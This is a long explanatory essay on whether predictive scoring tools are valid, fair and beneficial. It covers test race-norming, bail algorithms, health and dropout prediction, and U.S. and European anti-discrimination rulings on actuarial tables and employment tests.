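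The committee estimated the battery's validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. The average was 0.30 after statistical corrections, and about 90% of jobs fell between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.30, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance. The test is useful to an employer with many vacancies, but its predictions about individuals will often be wrong.

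The committee used a study of 136 carpenters who already had jobs to show who bears these errors. It set arbitrary cutoffs for passing the test and for good work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed the test | 60 | 8 |
| Good worker, failed the test | 11 | 8 |
| Poor worker, passed the test | 9 | 5 |
| Poor worker, failed the test | 11 | 24 |

Among those who passed, 13% of white carpenters and 38% of black carpenters were poor workers, so a pass overstated how well black carpenters would do. But an employer who relied on the test would also have turned away the 15% of good white carpenters and 50% of good black carpenters who failed it. Supporters and critics of the test could both cite results for the same 136 people, much as Northpointe and ProPublica later drew opposite conclusions from the same defendants.

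The National Academies attributed the unequal errors to weak prediction, and emphasised that they fall on low scorers of every race. A short calculation shows why a group with lower average scores suffers more of them. Suppose two groups differ by m standard deviations on the test, and one regression line fits both, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. If the validity coefficient is r, average job performance differs by only rm. With m = 1 and r = 0.3, a gap of 1 on the test goes with a gap of 0.3 at work. Now compare people from the two groups who work equally well. The difference in performance accounted for r × rm of the gap in test scores, which leaves

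m − r²m = (1 − r²)m.

Workers from the lower-scoring group therefore score 0.91 standard deviations lower on average than equally good workers from the higher-scoring group. With a perfect test, r would be 1 and equally good workers from both groups would score the same.

The committee proposed (1 − r²)m as one possible adjustment to minority applicants' scores. The Service already added the full m, which is almost the same at such low validities, and the committee slightly preferred that method because it was simpler. One of the committee's simulations assumed a validity of 0.2 and a gap of 0.9. In it, offices that referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score would refer only 4% of minority applicants, compared with 20% if they ranked the two groups separately. Separate rankings would lower the correlation between ranking and job performance only from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23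 to 0.18 if the test slightly overpredicted black workers' performance. The committee judged that the harm raw scores did to minority applicants was far out of proportion to the gain in performance.

The committee therefore recommended that the Service continue to adjust the scores of black and Hispanic applicants, but it called the failure to inform applicants deceptive. It wanted employers and applicants to see both the percentile, with the comparison group named, and the person's chance of being a better-than-average worker, calculated the same way for everyone. In the committee's illustration, a black applicant at the 84th percentile of her group has a 50% chance, and a white applicant at the 84th percentile of his has a 60% chance. An employer would then know both what the test predicted and how far the ranking departed from that prediction.

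### The critics and the ban

Gottfredson set out the objections in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* in 1994. She had campaigned against the practice, so her account is partisan, but several of her points are strong. One is that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific finding. It wrote in its summary that the unequal errors provided "scientific grounds" for adjusting minority scores, but the statistics showed only where the errors fell. To justify an adjustment, the committee also needed the premise that a test's failings should not fall hardest on people already burdened by discrimination. Many people would accept this premise, which the committee stated elsewhere as its own judgment, but it is an answer to Messick's ethical question, not a statistical finding.

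Gottfredson also objects that the remedy did not fit the problem. Good workers with low scores can belong to any race, but the Service adjusted the scores of all black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. She simulates the effect on the carpenters by raising all the black carpenters' scores until good workers of both races fail at similar rates. The number of good black carpenters who fail drops from 8 of 16 to 2, but the number of poor ones who pass rises from 5 of 29 to 17, so 12 of the 18 people who gain are poor workers. This is a real drawback, though it comes from one small study in which black and white carpenters differed more in both test scores and performance ratings than the committee assumed for most jobs.

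She also objects to the committee's measurements. Dividing workers into good and poor hides differences within each category, and good white workers tended to outperform good black workers. The results also depend on where the cutoffs are. She adds that the committee understated the battery's validity by correcting too little for unreliable ratings and not at all for the narrow range of scores among people who already have jobs. If so, raw scores were more useful to employers than the committee thought. The adjustment would change less, because even with a validity of 0.5, equally good black and white workers would still differ on average by three quarters of the original score gap.

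Congress ended the practice two years after the report. According to Gottfredson, staff at the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had begun citing the committee's reasoning when pressing large companies to adjust their scores, and the same reasoning appeared in documents accompanying a 1990 civil rights bill. The president vetoed that bill. Its sponsors tried again in 1991 and, anxious to show that they were not imposing quotas, agreed to ban score adjustments based on race, sex or ethnicity. The ban became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 with almost no opposition.

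The ban removed one remedy but did not change the committee's finding. An employer who ranks people by raw scores on a weak test will still turn away a larger share of the good workers in a lower-scoring group. The separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 would reduce that difference just as the Service's method did, because adding 10 points to one group's scores has the same effect as lowering its cutoff by 10.

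### Validity theory for algorithms

Coston and colleagues applied this tradition to predictive algorithms in 2022. They adapted the testing profession's kinds of validity into questions for an agency to discuss before it builds or buys a tool. Their main example is a child welfare hotline, where a call worker decides whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation.

The agency first describes the decision, then imagines what it would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. It might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. No database records that outcome, so the agency has to compare it with the outcomes it has data on. One is whether somebody reports the family again, but people may report a family when nothing is wrong, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour at the same level of risk. Another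 is whether officials later remove the child from home, which the agency can observe only if it investigates.

Researchers can test whether such a substitute is reasonable by checking it against a related outcome. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that predicts removal from home also identified children who were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Coston and colleagues cite this as an example of predictive validity. The finding makes the tool more credible as a measure of danger, but does not show whether an investigation would help the children it identifies.

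A hotline tool trained on accurate records can also give misleading scores. Suppose past investigations led to services that kept the children in certain families safe. The records would show good outcomes for those families, so a tool trained on those records would give similar families low scores. Call workers who followed the scores would then stop investigating the families who benefit most. The agency needs to know what would happen *without* an investigation, and only some of its past cases can show that. Kane's question about the remedial course is similar, because that decision also depends on what difference an intervention makes.

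Later questions cover whether each input has a plausible connection to the outcome and whether the past cases resemble future ones. For example, if a recent law requires teachers to report suspected neglect, the hotline will receive different kinds of calls. Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a checklist, since a checklist tends to imply that the agency will deploy the tool once it has ticked every box. So far they have only outlined the questions, with hypothetical answers, and they say practitioners and affected communities should help develop the questions.

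Their approach draws on both sides of the earlier debate. Like Shepard, they begin with the decision the tool is meant to inform. Like Cizek, they separate validity from the other things a justified use requires, including fairness, privacy and accountability. The hotline could therefore answer all their questions about validity well and still have to decide how many families it may investigate unnecessarily to find one child in danger.

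## Do accurate predictions lead to better decisions about people?

Child welfare agencies buy scoring tools hoping that fewer children will come to harm, and courts buy them hoping for fewer missed hearings or fewer people in jail. Coston and colleagues treated validity as a precondition for such benefits. Researchers who have looked for these benefits in courts, schools and hospitals have found them much harder to establish than accuracy.

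### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that predictive optimization fails to deliver what its developers promise. They define it as using machine learning to predict future outcomes and making decisions about individuals based on those predictions. The definition covers a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because that model copies past judgments instead of predicting an outcome. Software that sends police to particular places is also excluded because it does not make decisions about individuals.

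Wang and colleagues searched 387 news reports, papers, web pages and data science contests, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that were consequential, well documented and still in use.

| Tool | What its users care about | What it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
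| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whether to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Varies, e.g. graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
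| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to offer extra care |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

The Facebook tool seems to fit the definition poorly, because a high-risk assessment is someone's judgment and not a future event.

Wang and colleagues list seven shortcomings, which they think follow from the way developers build such tools:

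- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and tutoring will not change that.
- The target may differ from what the users care about, as arrests differ from crimes.
- The people in the data may differ from the people scored. Some places that use the PSA have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in the data behind the tool.
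- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two inputs predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Changing the algorithm cannot remove the differences in performance between groups that the impossibility theorems describe.
- People need a way to contest mistakes, but explaining decisions and reviewing appeals uses up the time that automation was meant to save.
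- People change their behaviour to get a better score. Americans rejected a plan to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gained, partly because patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant.

Wang and colleagues examined eight tools for seven shortcomings and found some evidence of every shortcoming in every tool. In 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for Velogica, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which could mean that it came from a similar tool or from their own analysis. They explain that developers disclose little and that few outsiders have studied some of the tools. The complaint about developers is fair, but the uneven evidence makes the case much stronger against COMPAS and the Allegheny tool than against the others.

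Wang and colleagues conclude that the developers of these tools and the agencies that use them should have to show that the tools are not harmful, whereas so far campaigners and journalists have had to show that they are. Under the paper's 27-question rubric, a developer without satisfactory answers should not go ahead. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that it fails "on its own terms", meaning by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise, but they still put the burden of proof on developers and agencies. They also accept that this burden should be heavier for some uses, such as a court predicting who will reoffend, than for others, such as a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday.

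Jon Kleinberg and other economists and computer scientists have argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that such problems are rare. In every case they examined, choosing the best action also required knowing what difference each possible action would make.

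### Could an algorithm have chosen better than New York's judges?

Bail is closer to the umbrella problem than most decisions are, because the judge already knows that a person in jail cannot skip a hearing. In 2018 Kleinberg and four co-authors used records from New York City to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had decided whom to release. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, the risk New York judges were supposed to consider.

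Nobody knows whether the people whom judges jailed would have turned up in court. The researchers got round this problem by using differences in how lenient judges were. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge. They then compared its results with the stricter judge's.

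According to the estimates, the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

One objection is that the judges may not have been trying to do what the algorithm did. A judge might release a risky defendant because he is the only carer for a small child, or jail a safer one because of something that happened in the courtroom and was never recorded. A report by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) addresses this with a method that the economist Ashesh Rambachan developed. The method tests whether judges' decisions are consistent with accurate predictions, while allowing judges to weigh jail against missed hearings in their own way and to use information that only they could see. According to Courthouse News, Rambachan's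 study of 758,027 decisions found that at least 32% of New York City judges made decisions that were inconsistent with accurate predictions, even with these allowances.

Many judges, then, seem to make avoidable mistakes about risk, and Wang and colleagues say little about how often a person would make a worse guess than the tool. But Rambachan's result doesn't show how much a tool would help, and the 2018 figures assume that judges always follow the algorithm. They also compare only two actions, release and jail. A court could instead help defendants get to their hearings, and a simulation built from past decisions to release or detain cannot estimate how many people would still need to be jailed if it did.

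### What Kentucky's judges did with their scores

Judges in Kentucky have had some form of risk score since 1976. In 2011 the state made the assessment mandatory and began to recommend release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%, but the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that it rose to 67%. More than half of the initial effect had gone by the start of 2016, and The Intercept (2020) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform, as saying that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

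The economist Alex Albright used the same reform to study why recommendations affect judges. Risk scores were already in use, so the recommendations added little information about the defendants. If judges cared only about information, their decisions should have stayed the same. But a recommendation can protect a judge's reputation. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point to the official recommendation to release him. Albright (2023) found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, which fits the reputational explanation.

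This is consistent with the small overall change, since only some cases are marginal. It also shows that a tool can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. The effect could be good if fear of blame had been making judges too harsh, but a recommendation to detain could presumably protect judges from blame in the same way.

The benefits did not reach everyone equally. Albright's 2019 research, as The Intercept describes it, found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. The later paper finds that the lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Albright traces this to differences in how closely judges followed the recommendations. The gap would widen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike, if the judges who ignored the recommendations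 happened to hear more Black defendants' cases. Either way, an audit of the scores would have missed the disparity, because it arose after the tool had produced them.

Kentucky also tried taking the decision away from judges, with a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) estimates that the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the change in rearrests is too small to distinguish from chance. People can disagree about whether that was a good trade, but they would be debating the policy's benefits and harms, which a validation study does not measure.

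### Accurate about the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the healthcare algorithm mentioned earlier, which predicted patients' costs although hospitals wanted to know patients' needs.

An accurate prediction of a patient's cost can still mislead about how ill the patient is. Suppose, as an invented example, that hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient but only $1,500 on each illness of a black patient, because black patients have more trouble getting appointments. A predicted cost of $6,000 is correct for both a white patient with three illnesses and a black patient with four. If the programme admits people with a predicted cost above $7,000, a white patient needs four illnesses to qualify and a black patient needs five.

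Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the real tool and calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This supports Wang and colleagues' point about targets, but it also suggests that they are too pessimistic about repairs. The developers could predict illness instead of cost, which would greatly benefit black patients. Illness would still be an imperfect target, because a programme that wants to prevent emergencies should look for the patients whom extra care would help most, and they may not be the sickest.

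### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's schools illustrate the difference between finding people who need help and helping them. In 2012 the state introduced its Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 facts about a pupil, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the chance that the pupil will finish high school on time. It labels about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. The state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first, and counsellors use the labels mainly when a new class arrives in ninth grade.

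Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. The system scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, compared with the PSA's 0.64 for new criminal activity in Bernalillo County. This is a good tool by the standards of social prediction, though most of the pupils it labels high risk still graduate on time.

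The scores were too pessimistic, especially for white pupils. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave white pupils a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. Both groups would get the high-risk label, but a school that helped pupils in order of risk would reach the white pupils first. The system was more accurate for non-white pupils but still put them at a disadvantage.

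Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoff to test whether the labels helped anyone. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's score and labels the pupil high risk if the adjusted score is below 0.785. Pupils with adjusted scores of 0.784 and 0.786 are nearly alike, but the first is labeled high risk and the second moderate. If pupils just below the cutoff graduate more often than those just above it, the likely reason is the label and whatever the school did because of it. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

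| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect, but the results don't establish that they had none. An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the upper cutoff to be included in the estimate, too few to distinguish such an effect from chance. The method also provides little evidence about the pupils at highest risk, who are far from any cutoff and whom teachers may have noticed without the labels.

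Two randomized trials of similar systems were too short to show whether more pupils graduated. In the first, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a warning system for a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites this trial as evidence that such systems can reduce both chronic absence and course failure, but Perdomo and colleagues mention only a small reduction in absence and no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. The second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

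The results may be weak because schools did not know how to act on the labels or could not afford to. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that nobody systematically recorded what help the flagged pupils received. Without those records, we can't tell whether a warning was useless or was useful but ignored by the school.

Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether the state needed individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income and race that a pupil's school and district predict dropping out well, and adding facts about the individual improves the prediction only slightly. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that giving extra resources to pupils in the worst-performing schools would raise graduation rates at least as much as using individual scores to decide who gets help. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be a "much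 more actionable" way to help.

The argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If a tutor can do a lot for a pupil who has started missing school but little for her classmate, a counsellor would want to be able to tell them apart. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places like New York City, where the social geography may be very different. Where the result does apply, even entirely accurate individual scores could add almost nothing, because the state could have found the same pupils from a list of schools.

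### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction about a person can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail made people more likely to reoffend, and they note that a higher interest rate can make a borrower less likely to repay. A court or bank that responds to a high risk score by setting higher bail or interest therefore helps make the prediction come true. Anyone who later compares the scores with the outcomes will count this as a success for the tool.

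In an extreme case, the tool may use no information about the defendants. Suppose it flags 500 of 1,000 defendants by tossing a coin, and that 20% of them would be arrested again if the court treated everyone alike. Judges set high bail for the flagged defendants. Many spend weeks in jail before they can pay, some lose their jobs, and 30% of the flagged defendants are arrested again after release.

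| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 |

A validation study would find that flagged defendants are one and a half times as likely to be arrested again. The tool would score 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even though it flags defendants at random. The PSA happens to have the same score for violent arrests in Bernalillo County. There is no reason to think the PSA got its score this way, but a study that only compares risk scores with outcomes cannot rule it out.

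The error can also grow. If the tool had flagged people for living in a certain district, the next version, trained on these records, would rate the district's residents as dangerous. Their higher rate of new arrests would be real, so recording arrests more carefully would not correct the mistake.

Help, by contrast, lowers a tool's apparent validity. If tutoring raised every flagged pupil's chance of graduating to that of the other pupils, the labels would no longer correlate with graduation, and an auditor might recommend scrapping a system that was working as intended. For this reason, Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy. The child welfare hotline could have the same problem with families whom past investigations had kept safe. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital tool that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted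 because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care.

Help that worked would make more pupils graduate than the system predicted, but it can't explain most of the gap between Wisconsin's low scores and actual graduation rates. White pupils with a score of 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, about 45 points above the prediction, while the labels seem to have raised graduation by about five points near most cutoffs.

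Detention is a further complication because it prevents new arrests while it lasts and may cause them afterwards. Researchers can separate the accuracy of a tool's predictions from the effects of acting on them by comparing similar people whom officials treated differently, as the Wisconsin study did around its cutoffs. In the coin-toss example, the two groups were alike to begin with, so any later difference between them must come from the bail.

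### Better predictions or more places?

An agency with money to spend on helping people can improve its tool or serve more people. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare the two. They imagine an agency that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population, such as the 20% who will be unemployed longest, and has the staff to screen a share α. The value of its system is the proportion of the worst-off people whom it screens. They measure the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, from 0 to 1. The comparison then comes down to what they call the *prediction-access ratio*:

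ratio = gain from screening more people / gain from better predictions.

The agency should hire more staff if the ratio is greater than the cost of extra screening divided by the cost of better predictions.

Their formula assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves. It gives the following results for an agency that wants to find the worst-off 20%.

| | Share screened | R² | Worst-off people found |
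|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.25 | 43.6% |
| Better predictions | 20% | 0.45 | 54.4% |
| More screening | 40% | 0.25 | 69.0% |

Doubling the screening yields about 2.4 times the benefit of the better model (25.4 / 10.8), so the agency should double the screening unless doing so costs more than 2.4 times as much. Raising R² by 0.2 would also be a remarkable achievement in this field.

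Small improvements in prediction matter most when existing predictions are either very poor or almost perfect. If R² is close to 0, the agency is choosing almost at random, and even a crude model helps a lot. If R² is close to 1 and there are just enough places for everyone in need, better predictions can correct the last few mistakes. Most public programmes are somewhere in between, where adding places usually helps more than improving predictions. The advantage of adding places is greatest when a programme can reach only a small fraction of the people who need it.

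Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied a predictive model using records of 553,980 periods of unemployment in Germany. The model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year. Screening 10% of jobseekers would have found 28% of these long-term cases, and screening 25% would have found 56%. To find three quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, compared with about 11% if the model were perfect. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term cases than the complex model. An office could make up the difference with a few extra appointments, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to jobseekers.

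These results apply only to some kinds of decision. The calculation assigns no harm to screening someone who did not need it, which is reasonable for career advice but not for jail. Doubling the number of people a court detains would also catch more future offenders, but that would not be an improvement in access. The calculation also covers only whether the office finds the right people, not whether it helps them. If its training courses don't work, finding more people at risk of long-term unemployment will not help them get jobs.

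### Correcting a vendor's scores

Many schools and colleges cannot improve their predictions because they buy the tool from a company that will not let them see or change the model. They can adjust only the scores it produces. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on a warning system under simulated vendor restrictions, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario.

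The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small, marginalized groups remained badly served. McConvey and colleagues call it *fairness theatre* when the fairness figures on a college's dashboard become more equal but the errors students bear stay the same or get worse. They do not mean that anyone intends to deceive. The study covers one college, and they present its findings as an indication of what may happen elsewhere.

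McConvey and colleagues describe an imaginary student from abroad who is struggling in his third language. International students at his college have usually completed their courses, so the system expects him to succeed and no adviser contacts him. Suppose there are 100 international students, 20 of whom are struggling, and the system flags 5 of the 100, compared with 20% of domestic students. The college can equalize the rates by flagging 15 more international students, but if the scores don't distinguish those who are struggling from the rest, only about 3 of the 15 will be struggling. Both groups will then be flagged at the same rate, but most of the struggling international students still won't be contacted, because adjusting the output doesn't add the information the model lacked. The college might do better to invite every international student to a meeting in the first month.

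### What a developer could show

The evidence that predictive tools help people is weaker than the evidence that they predict accurately. Wisconsin's system predicted well, but its effect on graduation remains uncertain. The large gains in New York were simulated, and Kentucky's experience suggests that judges using the tool would have achieved much less. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that a validation study should not be enough to justify a tool. Their presumption against such tools is harder to defend where the alternative is a judge who predicts badly, because a court that rejects the tool also keeps people in jail by mistake. It would be fairer to ask anyone who proposes a way of making decisions, with or without an algorithm, for evidence of how it affects people.

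A school system could test whether individual risk scores help more pupils graduate. It could assign schools by lottery to receive either the scores and a budget for tutoring, or the same budget without the scores. If graduation rose equally in both groups, the increase would be due to the money rather than the scores. Pupils flagged in eighth grade take about four years to graduate, so a company that wanted to sell its tool this year would have to admit that it did not yet know whether the scores helped.

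## When does the law forbid or restrict the use of a valid predictor?

The law usually lets a company sell scores before it can show that they help anyone, but legislators and judges have restricted the use of accurate predictions for decades. Some laws forbid decisions based on a particular fact about a person, such as sex. Others let employers use almost any fact if they can justify the resulting disparities. Some newer laws forbid using predictions for certain purposes, or give people the right to have a human review the decision.

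### Sex and the price of a pension

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid the same monthly pension to men and women with the same age, salary and length of service. Mortality tables and its own experience showed that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than its male employees, so their pensions would cost more in total. It therefore made women contribute 14.84% more than men.

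In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was illegal for an employer to require larger pension contributions from women than from men. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Both sides accepted that women live longer on average. But many women die earlier than the average man, and such a woman would take home less pay throughout her career and get no extra benefit in return.

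The Department argued that men would subsidize women if everyone paid the same. Suppose a man would otherwise contribute $100 a month and a woman $114.84. If the fund collected the same total in equal shares, everyone would pay $102.47, so each man would pay $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less. The Court answered that people with low risks always subsidize people with high risks in group insurance. Unmarried workers, for example, help pay for the pensions of married ones. The Court also found that Title VII has no exception for differences in cost.

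Chief Justice Burger dissented from this part of the ruling in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*. He pointed out that insurers had used sex-based tables since at least 1843 and had repeatedly verified them, and that no employer can know in advance when a particular person will die. The second point is a good reply to the majority's example that an employer may not reject a tall woman because women on average are too short for the job. An employer can measure a woman's height, but the Department could not identify which women would die early. An employer that uses a table pooling men and women also judges each worker by an average, but of a larger group.

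The Court's other reasons are stronger. It thought classifying workers by sex tends to preserve traditional assumptions about groups, and it noted that men's heavier smoking may explain part of the difference in lifespan. It also observed that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races, and that a law meant to make race irrelevant at work could not allow lower take-home pay on that basis.

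*Manhart* also shows that American law does not always require calibration. A mortality table that pools men and women underestimates women's average lifespan and overestimates men's, so it is not calibrated by sex. Hedden was inclined to let a tool use group membership where calibration requires it, but Title VII forbids an employer to use sex this way when setting pension contributions.

Five years later the Court dealt with pension payments. Arizona let its employees defer part of their pay and invest it with companies the state had chosen, all of which paid women smaller monthly annuities than men. According to Education Week (1983), Nathalie Norris would get $320 a month, while a man with the same investment would get $354. The state argued that the two annuities were worth about the same because women would collect theirs for longer. Without interest, the totals would be about equal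 if men collected for an average of 180 months and women for 199.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). The annuities are equal in value only if we predict each person's lifespan from sex, which is what *Manhart* had forbidden. The companies' tables left out smoking, weight and medical history. In dissent, Justice Powell (1983) warned that employers might have to stop offering life annuities. A majority limited the cost of the change by applying the new rule only to benefits from future contributions.

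These rulings restrict only some uses of the tables. Under *Manhart*, an employer may consider how many women it employs when it estimates the total cost of a pension plan. It may also set aside equal contributions for every employee and let each retiree buy the largest annuity she can find on the open market. Title VII does not stop insurers on that market from using sex-based tables, so a woman in Norris's position could still receive $320 a month.

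### The European rule

European law at first contained the kind of exception that the American court had refused to read into Title VII. A 2004 directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums in contracts made after 21 December 2007. But as JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) explains, Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it.

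On 1 March 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the European Court of Justice struck down the exception, with effect from 21 December 2012. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court relied on the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on the directive's own aim of equal treatment in insurance. An exception with no end date would have let member states put off that aim forever. The ruling did not depend on any flaw in the data. In effect, the legislature had decided that men and women were like cases for pricing insurance, and the court held it to that decision.

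The ruling still allows insurers to use facts that correlate with sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) let a motor insurer charge more for a powerful engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. Men may therefore still pay more on average, but insurers can no longer charge a man more because of his sex.

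### Victims of abuse

California is one of the states that forbid what Amy's insurer did in Hellman's example. Under its Insurance Code, insurers may not refuse coverage or charge a different rate because someone is, has been or may be a victim of domestic violence. An insurer may not defend such a decision by showing that victims die younger.

But the law is narrower than Hellman's principle. A Californian insurer may consider a medical condition caused by abuse, as long as it ignores the cause and treats everyone with the same condition alike. If a woman's partner gave her a lasting brain injury, her insurer can charge her more because of the injury, but not because she was abused. Hellman would see a reason against both increases, because the injury is an immediate effect of the injustice. The law is closer to Eidelson's complaint about insurers that exploit the abuse itself.

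### Tests that an employer must justify

Title VII does not forbid employers to use ability tests, but a test can be illegal if it excludes more people from one group than from another. The Supreme Court established this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had openly kept black workers in the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina power station. By the time Title VII took effect, the company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two standard tests from anyone who wanted a better job. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included these two, compared with 6% of black candidates.

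Duke Power had not shown that either requirement measured the ability to do the work, and white employees who had met neither were doing well. The Court held that good intentions were no defence. It noted that black people in the state had long received an inferior education in segregated schools, and said that employers may not use neutral-looking rules to "freeze" the results of past discrimination.

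Lawyers call this kind of claim *disparate impact*. Congress wrote its rules into Title VII in 1991, in the same Act that banned race-based score adjustments. A case has three stages.

| Stage | Who has the burden | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The worker | A particular practice excludes a larger share of one group |
| Job-relatedness | The employer | The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity |
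| Alternatives | The worker | Another practice would serve the employer with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it |

Unequal selection rates oblige an employer to explain a test, but they do not make it illegal. Fleisher gives all the statistical criteria roughly the same role. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is evidence of a disparity if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

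An employer can answer at the second stage with a validity study, if the study is good enough. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill hired an expert shortly before trial to compare workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court rejected the study. The scores predicted the rankings for some jobs but not others, and nobody knew what standard the supervisors had used. The workers in the study were mostly white and experienced, while the mill gave the tests to younger applicants who had never done the work, many of whom were not white. The same problems of target and population came up with pretrial tools, and they can make a study useless in court even if its figures are correct.

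An employer can lose at the third stage even if a good study shows that its test is valid. Suppose the test passes 20% of white applicants and 4% of black applicants, and its scores correlate at 0.3 with job performance. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.2, well below four fifths, but the employer can probably show that the test is job-related. The applicants then find a practical exercise that costs the same, predicts performance equally well, and passes 20% of white applicants and 12% of black applicants. If the employer refuses to switch, it can lose the case.

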